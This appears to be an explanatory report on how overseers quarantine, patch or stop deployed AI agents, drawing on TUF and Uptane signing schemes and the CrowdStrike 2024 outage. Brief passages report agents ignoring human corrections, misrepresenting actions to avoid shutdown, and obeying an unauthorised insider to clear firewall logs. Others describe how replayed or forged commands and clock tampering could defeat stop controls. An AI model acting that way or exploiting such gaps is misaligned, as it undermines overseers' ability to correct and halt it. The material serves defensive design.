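# Quarantining, Patching and Disabling AI Agents Remotely

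## What an overseer can do to a deployed agent, and how the order reaches it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying goods. Agents make mistakes, attackers sometimes take control of them, and the person responsible is seldom at the machine where the agent runs. That person, or the company or authority entitled to step in, is the agent's overseer. The overseer's orders and updates reach the agent, or the systems it depends on, through a route called the command channel.

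A programmer can read ordinary software's code and list what it will do, but an agent's model selects each action as the work proceeds. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) conclude in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that someone must therefore control an agent while it runs, not only when it is built. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that a fault can spread through a group of agents faster than a person can react.

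A hypothetical kitchen-goods wholesaler uses a purchasing agent that checks stock every night and reorders whatever is running low. One supplier changes its catalogue from single items to cases of twelve. The agent keeps entering the number of single items needed, so each order to that supplier now brings twelve times that number.

### The parts of an agent and who controls them

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and treats each as a possible point of oversight. Credentials are worth listing separately, because an overseer can withdraw them without changing anything else.

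| Part | In the purchasing agent | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the next step: what to reorder and how much | The developer, who holds the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model); the company itself, if it runs a downloaded copy |
| Harness | Passes tasks to the model and carries out the actions it chooses | The company, or the vendor that supplied the agent |
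| Credentials | Keys and tokens for the ordering portal and the stock database | The company, and the services that issue them |
| Tools | Ordering portal, stock database, e-mail | The company decides which to connect; outside firms run many of them |
| Host computer | The rented machine on which the harness runs | The cloud provider owns it; the company can switch off its own rented share |

No one in the table can take every action listed. The developer can refuse to serve the wholesaler's requests but cannot cancel a token that the supplier issued. The wholesaler can disconnect the portal but cannot alter the model it rents. Reid and colleagues therefore treat a company and its AI vendor as joint deployers of one agent. The actions also differ in how much they stop. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "instance" for a model running for one particular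 user, with its own history, memory and tools. If the developer withdraws the model, every customer's instances stop, even though the wholesaler wants to stop only its own.

An overseer may not be able to tell at first which part is at fault. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical company that gives its procurement agent wide access to finance, e-mail and contracts. An attacker takes over one minor tool and gains all of the agent's access. The model and the harness are sound, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

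### The measures, from throttling to disabling

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a control system for agents on supercomputers that responds more severely to more serious violations. It first limits the agent's processor time and memory, then cuts off shared storage, then suspends the job, and finally terminates the job and revokes the credentials. A business overseer has more options, some of which repair the agent instead of restraining it.

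Throttling an agent limits how fast it works. A cap of two orders an hour would slow the losses here, but a processor limit would do little because placing an order takes hardly any computing. Everything else, including the error, keeps running. The overseer can lift the cap at any time, so throttling suits the stage when someone suspects a fault and wants to investigate before doing more.

Removing a tool or a capability stops one kind of action. Without the ordering portal, the purchasing agent can still read stock figures and draft orders for a human buyer to check, and reconnecting the portal restores it fully. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, provides for this kind of restriction where full termination would cause significant loss. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, also wants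 controls that can narrow an agent's permissions, modify the details of an action or escalate it to a person, as well as allow or deny it. Choosing what to block is difficult. Oswal and Cadeddu object that many gateways, the checkpoints through which an agent's requests must pass, can open or close a route without judging the requests sent along it. Such a gateway could close the ordering portal but would not catch a wrong quantity on an order, which is the wholesaler's problem. Even with the portal closed, the agent could still place orders by e-mail with the suppliers that accept them.

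Suspending an agent stops it before its next step and preserves its state. The suspended process sends no new orders, but orders it has already sent are still on their way, its credentials remain valid, and any helper agents it started may keep running. The agent is easy to resume as long as its state survives, but it will still have the same misunderstanding about cases. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, operators of NVIDIA's OpenShell, a product that runs agents in sealed-off environments, can make a suspension permanent by deleting the agent's environment.

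Quarantine cuts the agent off from tools, networks and other agents while keeping its state and records for investigation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the steps: revoke credentials, block outgoing traffic, freeze queues of pending work, copy the agent's working environment, and preserve its logs, conversations and memory. The agent may continue to run. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows a system to survive in containment as long as it can no longer operate freely, and leaves neutralising it to a later step. For the wholesaler, quarantine stops the buying and preserves the evidence, where an investigator would find the old item counts beside the new catalogue. The overseer can reverse the quarantine by reconnecting the agent with fresh credentials.

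Revoking a credential means declaring it invalid before it expires. Revocation takes effect at the service, so if the supplier's portal refuses the token, it makes no difference whether the agent is running, suspended or copied to another machine. The agent itself keeps running and may keep retrying, and its other credentials still work. An overseer normally issues a new credential rather than restoring the revoked one. If the wholesaler let the agent use the head buyer's own login, revoking it locks out the head buyer as well.

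A patch changes the model, its instructions, its filters or its harness to correct the fault. Here it might be one line in the instructions about cases of twelve or, more dependably, a check in the harness that compares each order with past consumption. The company can make either change itself, but it has to wait for the developer to fix a fault in the model. A patch prevents further wrong orders while the rest of the agent keeps working, but it does not correct earlier ones. *SoK* advises turning each incident into a test that the repaired agent must pass. If the patch is worse than the fault, the overseer can undo it with a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version.

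Rollback is quick, and it works when the fault arrived with an update. It would not help the wholesaler, because the supplier changed the catalogue and last month's version of the agent would misread it too. Rollback also does not reverse what the agent has already done. Chan and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, since banks can void a fraudulent payment but some actions are practically impossible to undo. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a small real case in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The wholesaler can cancel orders that the supplier has not yet shipped, but it will have to negotiate returns for the rest.

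Disabling the agent means ending its process and removing its scheduled start and credentials so that it cannot start again. Someone must then do all of the agent's buying by hand. Any sub-agents it started may keep running. Reid and colleagues describe such sub-agents as invisible and ungoverned after their supervisor has been terminated, and recommend that a shutdown extend to every agent the supervisor started. The company can redeploy the agent if it has kept the configuration, but the working state is lost unless a copy was saved.

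### Asking the model and stopping the agent

The head buyer's quickest option is to type "stop ordering" into the agent's chat window. This is only a request, because it reaches the model as more text and its effect depends on what the model produces in response. It often works, and unlike an abrupt shutdown, it lets the agent finish or cancel a half-completed order. Developers also train for this. Anthropic reinforces pausing in ambiguous situations, and reports that its model Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones.

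It is unreliable when the model's understanding is at fault. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 one agent invented a contact list of 93 people, and four agents spent four days looking for it, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. The search ended when a human stepped in. Those models are now old, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still warned in 2026 that agents may bypass system-level instructions and may misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down.

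An enforced stop acts through something the model does not control, such as the supplier's portal, the cloud provider's console or a gateway between the agent and its tools. Oswal and Cadeddu call checks inside the agent's process the most common approach and structurally the weakest, since whatever breaks the agent can also break the check. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from security incidents at three AI developers, requires kill mechanisms to use identities and infrastructure that the agent cannot reach. A stop button in the harness meets that standard only if the agent cannot alter the harness.

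### An order to stop, or a permission that runs out

Enforced stops follow two basic designs. In one, the agent runs until an order arrives. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for Aurite AI, a company developing such a system, include a kill switch whose setting the system checks before it authorises any action. The order only needs to reach this checkpoint, not the agent, and it takes effect at the agent's next action. The drawback is that the system must check every request. Oswal and Cadeddu add that operators will hesitate to use a slow kill switch.

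The alternative is an expiring authorisation, a permission to run that lapses unless the overseer renews it. The same system issues credentials that last minutes, and revoking one means not issuing the next. Suppose the purchasing agent places an order every two minutes and its credential lasts ten. If the overseer decides to stop the agent just after a renewal, about five more wrong orders go out, whereas the kill switch would have let none through.

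If a network failure cuts the overseer off, an agent that waits for an order keeps buying, while an agent that needs renewal stops within ten minutes. But the renewing service can also fail, and then it halts agents that were doing nothing wrong. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge this drawback in their own checkpoint, which refuses every action when it is unavailable. They use both designs together, so agents stop quickly in normal conditions and more slowly when the order cannot get through. Their evidence is limited to private pilots, and they report no measured outcomes.

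### What a sound command needs

A command needs proof of origin, because a forged "resume" could restart the wrong orders and a forged "stop" could let a rival shut down the wholesaler's purchasing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend cryptographic signing for authorised commands. A digital signature, made with a secret key and checked with a public one, shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it. Their guidance illustrates the risk of omitting such a check with an agent that installs security updates. An insider with no authority over the agent asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Because a signature only identifies the sender, the company must already have decided whose commands count. Reid and colleagues want human reviewers to have explicit authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke tool access or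 roll back pending actions, since otherwise they can approve but not intervene.

A valid signature does not show that a command is current. Suppose the wholesaler resumes its suspended agent on Tuesday and suspends it again on Wednesday. Anyone who copied Tuesday's signed order could send it again on Thursday to resume the agent. A serial number or an expiry time inside the signed message lets the receiver reject the old order.

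The command must also name its target. Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each instance, so that an overseer can act against one agent and trace the helpers it created. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested precise revocation on a group of attacking agents, each with its own signed identity, by planting a false credential as bait. Three agents used it, and the system revoked each at first use, between 39 and 59 seconds after serving the bait. It refused their 58 later requests while the other agents kept their access. In another run, a legitimate agent also used the bait and lost its access, though it already held the correct key. Leaving the other agents running is a mistake if the whole group is at fault. If the wholesaler runs one helper per supplier, it can stop just the faulty one, but a fault in the helpers' shared instructions would require stopping them all.

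The overseer then needs to confirm that the order took effect. A console that displays "suspended" shows only that someone sent the order, so the wholesaler would do better to ask the supplier whether new purchase orders are still arriving. Tallam's design lets no action proceed until every relevant control, such as those on the network or the host computer, confirms that it has carried out the decision. Confirming a repair takes longer than confirming a stop. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes between blocking an event, repairing the faulty item, and repairing whatever the agent later derived from that item. The purchasing agent may have recorded the inflated quantities in its memory as normal demand, in which case it would still order too much after receiving a corrected instruction about cases.

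Finally, the agent needs a safe default for when contact is lost. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer the matter to a person when in doubt, though they also ask for designs that keep some functions going when others fail. For the wholesaler, stopping is clearly the better default, because half a day without orders costs less than a warehouse full of saucepans. A hospital whose agent buys medicines might instead let it continue with small routine orders and hold the rest for a pharmacist. Somebody has to choose the default before the agent starts work, because the overseer can't send instructions once contact is lost. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) argues that recovery in general should be planned in advance.

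## Signed commands and updates: The Update Framework and Uptane

A digital signature identifies the sender of an update only while nobody else can use the secret key. In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server where the makers of Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, signed their official software. A passphrase protected the signing key, but staff typed it on that same server. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, point out that an intruder who captured the passphrase could have taken over any Fedora computer that then fetched an update. Fedora's staff later sent out a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, but anyone who had stolen the old key could have done the same.

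At about the same time, an intruder reached a signing machine at Red Hat, another Linux distributor. Red Hat kept its key in hardware that would not release it, so the intruder probably never had a copy. But the intruder used the hardware to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, and Red Hat had no secure way to revoke its customers' trust in them. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat being able to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to holding the key.

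Many updaters instead check that they have reached the right server over an encrypted connection. Justin Cappos, a co-author of the 2010 paper, objected to this in a talk reported by LWN, a Linux news site. The server needs its private key to answer each request, so the key has to be on the machine attackers are most likely to reach. Samuel and colleagues surveyed the update systems of the time and found that every one that used signed files relied on a single key's signature. None used signed files to show that its information was up to date.

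### The four roles

Cappos and his co-authors designed The Update Framework (TUF) to stay safe when an attacker holds some of the keys. Work on it began in late 2009 and drew on the updater for Tor, an anonymity network. TUF divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys. The roles sign metadata, small files that identify the software by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.

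| Role | What its holders sign | Where the keys belong | How long the signed file should last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys trusted for every role, including root, and the number of signatures each role needs | Offline, with several holders | Long, in some projects several years |
| Targets | The length and hashes of each approved file | Offline, with several holders | About until the next release is due |
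| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline, though some projects automate it | Slightly longer than the usual gap between changes to the targets file |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot file | Online, usually a single key | Short: a day or two where copies of the server synchronise daily |

Samuel and colleagues, who call the snapshot role the release role, recommend these lifetimes. The lifetimes follow from how the keys are used. A program can sign a new timestamp every hour without anyone's help, but signing a new root file requires several people to fetch keys from safes, and each use exposes those keys to some risk.

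### One update, check by check

Suppose the vendor of the wholesaler's purchasing agent fixes the catalogue error. Version 8 of the harness compares each order with past consumption and holds back any that is far too large. The vendor's targets signers enter version 8's length and hash in targets file 21 and sign it. Snapshot file 58 then lists targets file 21, and timestamp file 412 lists snapshot file 58. The wholesaler's machine still has the previous versions of these files, which are targets 20, snapshot 57 and timestamp 411. It also has root file 3, which descends from a root file supplied with the original installation. That first root file was needed because TUF cannot establish trust from nothing.

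The updater on the wholesaler's machine records the time at which it starts and then works through the roles in a fixed order.

The machine starts with root and asks for root file 4. If there is none, it keeps file 3 and checks that it has not expired. If there is one, enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys must have signed it. A machine that has been off for a year goes through every root file it missed, in order, so that a chain of signatures connects the keys it shipped with to those in force today.

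Next, the updater checks the timestamp file's signature against the root file's list and compares version numbers. Anyone who replays timestamp 410 fails here, because the machine already holds 411. The expiry date guards against a freeze attack, in which someone between the vendor and the machine keeps supplying old but genuine files so that the fix never arrives. The attacker can still block the update, but once the timestamp expires, the updater reports a possible attack instead of reporting that everything is current.

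Under the specification, if the server returns exactly the timestamp that the machine already holds, the updater stops without an error before checking expiry. This is normal when nothing has changed, but it also happens during a freeze, so an implementer who follows only this step could miss one. Another clause forbids trusting any expired file, so a careful implementer will also check the expiry of the stored copy.

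The updater then fetches the snapshot file and compares its hash with the one in the timestamp file. It checks the snapshot's signature, version and expiry, and confirms that no targets file has a lower version number than before or is missing from the list. These checks prevent an attacker from combining genuine files that the vendor never published together, such as the new harness with an old list of supplier settings.

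The updater runs the same checks on the targets file against the snapshot before it downloads the harness. It stops the download at the length listed in the targets file, so nobody can fill the disk with an endless file, and then compares the harness's hash with the listed one. A forged harness fails this comparison unless the attacker also forges the targets file, which would then fail the signature check. If every check passes, TUF hands the harness to the ordinary installer.

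The updater checks the version number of the metadata, not of the software, so an overseer can still roll the software back. If version 8 of the harness turns out to be worse than the fault it was meant to fix, the vendor signs targets file 22, which lists version 7 again. The updater accepts this file because 22 is higher than 21. An attacker who wants version 7 back cannot sign file 22 and can only replay file 20, which the updater rejects.

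### Stolen keys, thresholds and offline storage

Because the roles depend on each other, stealing one role's keys usually gains an attacker little. According to Samuel and colleagues, an attacker who can answer the machine's requests and holds the timestamp key can freeze updates, but only until the other roles' files expire. If he also has the snapshot keys, he can mix files from different releases. The targets keys alone give him nothing, because the machine won't accept his targets file without a snapshot and a timestamp that point to it. To install malicious software, he needs the keys of all three roles, or those of root.

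In practice the protection is weaker, because a project that automates both the timestamp and the snapshot keeps two of the three sets of keys on networked machines, where one intrusion may reach both. The targets keys are then the only real barrier. This is the argument for threshold signatures. If a role has a threshold of m out of n, the device accepts a file only if at least m of the role's n key holders have signed it, so an attacker with fewer than m keys cannot forge one.

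Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, and thefts are independent. An attacker then has a 5% chance of gaining control of a role with one key, a 0.25% chance if the role requires both of two keys, and about a 0.12% chance if it requires any three of five. The last two schemes differ much more when keys are lost. If each key has a 5% chance of loss, the two-key role has a 9.75% chance of being unable to sign, against 0.12% for three of five. Samuel and colleagues consider two of two an acceptable minimum for a small project, but they warn that real probabilities of theft are difficult to determine. Independence is the weakest assumption, because five keys kept in one safe are roughly as secure as one key.

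They recommend thresholds for both root and targets, but not all projects follow this. *Tool release metadata*, a TUF-based specification from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires at least two root signatures in production but allows a single targets signature. If an operator also automates signing for the snapshot and timestamp roles, an attacker who steals those keys needs only one more, the targets key, to sign a malicious release that clients will accept.

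An offline key is kept on a machine or device with no network connection, so a remote intruder cannot use it. The Red Hat case shows why special hardware is not enough if it stays connected. TUF calls for storing every key offline except those for the timestamp and an optional list of mirror servers. It also bars automated keys from any role that devices ultimately trust for the files they install.

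An offline key is awkward for a busy repository, where thousands of developers publish at all hours. TUF therefore lets the targets signers delegate, which means authorising other keys to sign certain files only. The developer of one library can then release new versions of it but cannot change anyone else's. *Diplomat* (Colyer, 2016) summarises research on arranging such delegations for PyPI, the public repository of Python libraries. An analysis of download requests found that the scheme could protect over 99% of users even if an attacker controlled PyPI undetected for a month. Delegation also makes the metadata larger. When Samuel and colleagues gave each of PyPI's roughly 8,000 libraries its own role, the snapshot file grew to about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed, and it changed with every release.

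If a thief steals some keys, the root holders sign a new root file that omits them. But while he has the keys, the thief can sign files with enormous version numbers, so that every later genuine file looks like a replay, even after the keys are replaced. An updater that sees new timestamp or snapshot keys in the root file therefore deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, which resets the version numbers it checks against. No comparable repair exists if a thief holds enough root keys to meet the threshold. In that case, the specification advises assuming that he has already installed malware on the affected machines, and calls safe recovery nearly impossible.

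### Uptane: approving software and directing it

Unlike a library repository, a carmaker has to choose software for each car individually. A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, and the right software for each depends on the model, the supplier and what is already installed in the others. Each car therefore needs its own signed list, and signing that list when the car asks for it requires an online key. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems let a carmaker tailor updates to each vehicle or survive a break-in at its update server, but not both.

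Uptane, a standard for updating software in ground vehicles, extends TUF with a second repository. The Image repository holds all approved software. People run it, add to it fairly rarely, and keep its keys offline. The Director repository is an automated service with online keys and a database of every car and control unit. It signs the list of software a particular car should install, but can choose only software approved in the Image repository.

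An update to a car's brakes shows how the two work together. The supplier of the brake control unit signs a new version of its software, using authority that the carmaker has delegated for that unit. The carmaker adds it to the Image repository. When a car next makes contact, its main control unit, the Primary, sends the Director a signed report on each unit. Each report gives the unit's serial number, the software installed, the time, any attack the unit has detected and a number that changes on every cycle. The Director compares all this with its database and should reject a report if it has already seen the changing number. It then works out which versions are compatible and signs a list that assigns software to each unit by serial number.

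The Primary then runs the TUF checks on both repositories and confirms that their descriptions of the brake software match. The brake unit makes its own checks, ideally saves a copy of the old version, and installs the new one at a safe moment, for instance when the car is parked. It then produces a new signed report. It must do this even if a check or download fails, so the carmaker can tell a failed update from a car that has lost contact.

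A thief with the Director's keys can therefore order only software that the carmaker has approved. He could still try to order an old version with a known flaw, or brake software meant for another model. Uptane guards against this with a release counter, which may never go down, and a hardware identifier. The Image repository's signers confirm both. But Uptane only recommends these two fields, and a carmaker that omits them loses the protection. The counter also makes a deliberate rollback more work than in TUF, because the carmaker has to reissue the old software under a higher number.

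Uptane makes a further concession to control units with too little memory or computing power for the full procedure, letting them check only the Director's signed list. Such a unit depends on the Primary to compare that list with the Image repository. The standard assumes that an attacker will not control both repositories, or both the Primary and another unit in the same car.

One Uptane rule is especially relevant to stop orders. When the Director has nothing for a car to install and signs an empty list, the standard requires that list to name the vehicle. Otherwise, an attacker could record the empty list sent to one car and replay it to another that needed a repair.

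A company that runs many agents could divide authority in the same way. The vendor's staff would sign approved harness versions and instruction files with offline keys, and an automated service would decide which agent runs which version. An attacker who broke into that service could assign an agent the wrong approved version but could not give it unapproved instructions. Uptane does not address malware inside a trusted package, and neither framework tests whether approved software works. A genuine update can still disable computers, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024.

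### What the published standards cover

Both frameworks were written for conventional software, but TUF works with any kind of file, so a vendor can use it to distribute model weights, a harness or a page of instructions without changing the specification. Uptane is more specific to vehicles, since its reports and identifiers describe a vehicle's control units. The Uptane standard mentions medical devices and autonomous aircraft as possible extensions, but not AI agents.

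The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has a standard for signing model files, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into units. The publisher computes a hash of each file, puts the hashes in one list and signs the list. The signature goes in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. Publishers can sign with keys they already have or use a service called Sigstore, so that they don't have to manage long-lived keys.

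Signing matters more for models than for ordinary programs, because nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast interview, Mihai Maruseac describes researchers who put malicious copies of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to show that a familiar name doesn't make a model trustworthy. He also mentions interns who sabotaged a rival's training run by altering a saved checkpoint. Signing the finished model would not reveal such tampering, because the publisher would unknowingly sign the damaged weights.

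Sites that distribute models have begun signing them. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its catalogue, and OpenSSF reports that the model-sharing site Kaggle creates a signature at upload and verifies it on its own servers. The protection is incomplete until the software that loads a model also rejects one with a bad signature. In July 2026, Maruseac still described this as a possible future for frameworks such as PyTorch.

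The standard is less advanced for agents. Maruseac plans to extend it to datasets, agent cards (which describe agents), and the instruction files that many agents read, such as AGENTS.md. He expects few code changes because the signing library already treats a model as a folder of files. The harder task is combining many signed claims about one model, such as test scores or a record of how someone compressed it. An early proposal gives each claim its own line in a file, but he acknowledges that somebody could delete a line. TUF's snapshot file addresses a similar problem by listing everything that should be present.

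The OMS format also has no equivalent of the timestamp role. The signature on last year's model remains valid even after the publisher finds a serious fault in the model, so an operator also needs something like TUF to learn whether a newer version exists. OMS helps only those who hold the model files. The wholesaler rents its model and never receives the weights, so it has nothing to verify. Sharif argues in an Internet-Draft (a proposal, not an adopted standard) that no production system signs a model's individual outputs in a way that ties them to a specific version of the model.

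None of these documents defines an order to stop an agent.

### Building a stop order from the same parts

An overseer can build a signed command from the parts already described. If the wholesaler wants to suspend its purchasing agent, it signs a message containing sequence number 43, the action "suspend" and the identifier of that one instance. A controller outside the agent's reach, perhaps in the gateway, checks the signature, identifier and number, then refuses the agent's next request.

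The controller must store the highest sequence number it has accepted somewhere that survives a restart. TUF requires updaters to save their metadata to permanent storage for the same reason. Cloud operators often restore a machine from a saved image, and if the sequence number is part of that image, the restore brings back an older number and can make an old "resume" command valid again. The controller should therefore keep the number on a separate service that the agent cannot write to.

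A device that rejects an expired update stays as it was, which is usually harmless, but a controller that rejects an expired stop order leaves a faulty agent running. A "resume" order and the agent's permission to run should therefore expire quickly, while a stop order should stay in force until a later signed order replaces it. The overseer keeps sending the stop order until it reaches the controller.

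A reply that no order is waiting needs as much protection as an order, because an attacker can record the reply and replay it later to hide a stop order, as with Uptane's empty list. The reply should name the agent, carry an expiry time, and arrive in the same signed message as the renewal of the agent's permission. If the two are sent separately, a fault or an attacker could block the stop orders and let the renewals through.

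Offline keys with several holders are too slow for an emergency. The powers can be split so that one online key can only stop agents, while resuming or patching them takes two of three offline keys. A thief with the stop key could then halt the wholesaler's purchasing but could not make the agent buy anything. A saucepan wholesaler can tolerate that risk, but a hospital might want two people to agree before anyone stops the agent that orders its medicines, and accept a delay of some minutes. A thief with the stop key could also give an order a very high number to block later orders with lower numbers. The controller therefore needs TUF's remedy of starting a new count when the offline key holders replace the stolen key.

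The acknowledgement can use the same design as Uptane's version report. The controller signs a message with the agent's identifier, the number of the order it has carried out, the time and the last action it let through. The order number prevents anyone from passing off an acknowledgement of order 41 as an answer to order 43. The overseer should treat a missing acknowledgement as a sign the agent may still be running. Even a valid one proves only that somebody with the controller's key sent it, so an intruder who has taken over the controller can report a stop that never happened. The overseer should therefore also confirm any stop with the supplier.

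All of this depends on a reliable clock. Samuel and colleagues note that an attacker who can set back a machine's clock can make it accept expired files, and the same attack would extend an agent's permission to run. The controller should get the time from a source the agent cannot alter.

### How long a stop can take

The wholesaler also has an agent that corrects stock records across its warehouses at one record a second. Its controller checks for orders every 5 minutes. Each successful check also resets its authorisation to expire 60 minutes later. If a check fails, the controller keeps trying until it makes contact or the authorisation lapses. In this example, messages arrive instantly and a stop takes effect at the next action.

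When the channel works, the worst case is an order issued just after a check. The agent does not receive it until the next check, 5 minutes later, and can change up to 300 more records in that time. The length of the authorisation does not affect this limit.

When the channel is cut, the stop order never arrives and the agent runs until its authorisation lapses. In the worst case, the channel is cut just after a renewal and the overseer decides to stop the agent at that moment. The agent then runs for another 60 minutes and changes up to 3,600 more records. An overseer who decides 40 minutes into the outage waits at most 20 more minutes. After 60 minutes without contact, the overseer can rely on the agent having stopped, even without an acknowledgement, provided the controller and its clock are working correctly.

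With a 10-minute authorisation, the maximum stays at 300 records if the channel works and falls to 600 if it is cut. In general, the maximum number of further actions is the agent's rate multiplied by the checking interval if the channel works, or by the length of the authorisation if it does not.

| | 60-minute authorisation | 10-minute authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Longest delay, channel working | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
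| Further actions, channel working | 300 | 300 |
| Longest delay, channel cut | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Further actions, channel cut | 3,600 | 600 |
| Outage that is certain to stop a sound agent | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Idle time of a sound agent in a 30-minute outage | None | 20 to 25 minutes |

The last two rows show false stops, in which an outage halts an agent that is working properly. At the start of an outage, an agent with a 10-minute authorisation has between 5 and 10 minutes left, depending on when it last renewed. In a 30-minute outage it stands idle for 20 to 25 minutes and leaves between 1,200 and 1,500 records uncorrected. If a company ran 1,000 such agents, with their checks spread evenly over time, all of them would stop and the company would lose about 375 agent-hours. None would stop if the authorisations lasted 60 minutes.

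An 8-minute outage would stop only about 600 of the 1,000 agents, and one of less than 5 minutes would stop none. The company's own outage records are therefore the best guide to how long an authorisation should last. If the connection often fails for 15 minutes, a 10-minute authorisation will regularly halt the agents, and staff will be tempted to lengthen it or switch it off.

If the controller checks every minute, the maximum on a working channel drops from 300 records to 60. This requires five times as many requests but causes no additional false stops. It does not change the worst case when the channel is cut. To reduce that, the company can set different periods for different permissions, such as 60 minutes for reading stock records and 10 for changing them. In a half-hour outage, the agent would then keep reading and preparing corrections, and would apply them once it had renewed its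 permission to write.

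## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024: a genuine update that disabled its machines

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American cyber-security company, sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers and crashed millions of them. The file was CrowdStrike's own, so even a perfect signature check would have let it through.

### Frequent updates and deep access

CrowdStrike's product Falcon puts a program called a sensor on each computer it protects, to watch for signs of an attack and block it if possible. Attackers keep changing their methods, so CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes both. CrowdStrike puts new versions of the sensor through a long series of tests, then releases them to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faster method,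 Rapid Response Content, consists of files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike classes these files as configuration data, not code, and before the outage it did not release them in stages. Customers who had chosen to keep an older sensor still received the new rules at once if their sensor was version 7.11 or later.

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls the whole machine. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives several reasons why security companies want this. From the kernel, a sensor can observe the entire system, start before malware that loads early, and resist attempts to switch it off, even by someone with administrator rights. A kernel driver can also act sooner, according to Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows specialist interviewed by the trade publication CIO Dive. It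 can end a malicious process before the process does anything, whereas an ordinary program learns of the process only afterwards. But a failure in the kernel brings down the machine, while an ordinary program can fail and restart.

An enforced stop for an AI agent needs much the same qualities, so the CrowdStrike case also shows that a kill switch with that much power over a system can halt it by mistake.

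### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that the company's staff had missed for nearly five months. In February 2024 the company released sensor 7.11 with a new template for rules about named pipes, which programs use to exchange data. Engineers fill in a template's fields to make a rule, and the sensor compares each field with a value taken from the running machine. The new template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

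At first this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike's automated tests missed the fault because all 12 test cases also had a wildcard in that field. The template passed a stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike released the first rule the same day and three more in April, and all four worked.

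On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which specified what the 21st value had to be. A program called the Content Validator had compared the rules with the template's definition, which called for 21 fields, and approved them, but nobody had tried them in a working sensor. CrowdStrike says it trusted the March stress test, the validator and the success of the earlier rules. None of these showed that a sensor could run a rule that used the 21st field, because the stress test and the earlier rules had never used that field, and the validator checked the rule against the definition, not against the code that would run it.

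After the file arrived, the next named-pipe event crashed the machine. The sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20 and treated whatever came after the list in memory as an address, which was invalid. A simple check on the list's length would have prevented the error, but the code had none. CrowdStrike had designed this part of the sensor to handle faulty rules, but ordinary error handling cannot catch this kind of bad memory access in the kernel, so Windows stopped the whole machine.

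Microsoft's certification did not cover the fault either. CrowdStrike submits each new sensor version for testing together with the rule files current at the time, and the July rules did not exist when sensor 7.11 was tested. Testing of AI agents has the same gap. A company may test an agent thoroughly and then change one line of its instructions or filters a week later. The model and the harness are unchanged, but nobody has tested them with the new line.

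### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file reached about 8.5 million Windows devices. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute.

The update disabled less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run essential services. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) lists airlines, banks, hospitals and 911 emergency lines among the services disrupted. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights and put its loss at about $500 million. CIO Dive puts losses for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, at more than $5 billion.

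Jürgen Schmidt, who heads the security desk at the German technology publisher Heise, complained that CrowdStrike had reacted far too late. In *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster*, Schmidt (2025) later added the company's reply that it had stopped distribution in little more than an hour. That is not especially slow for people who have to notice a fault, find its cause and decide what to do, but it was too slow here because CrowdStrike had sent the file to everyone at once.

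### Why withdrawing the file did not revive the machines

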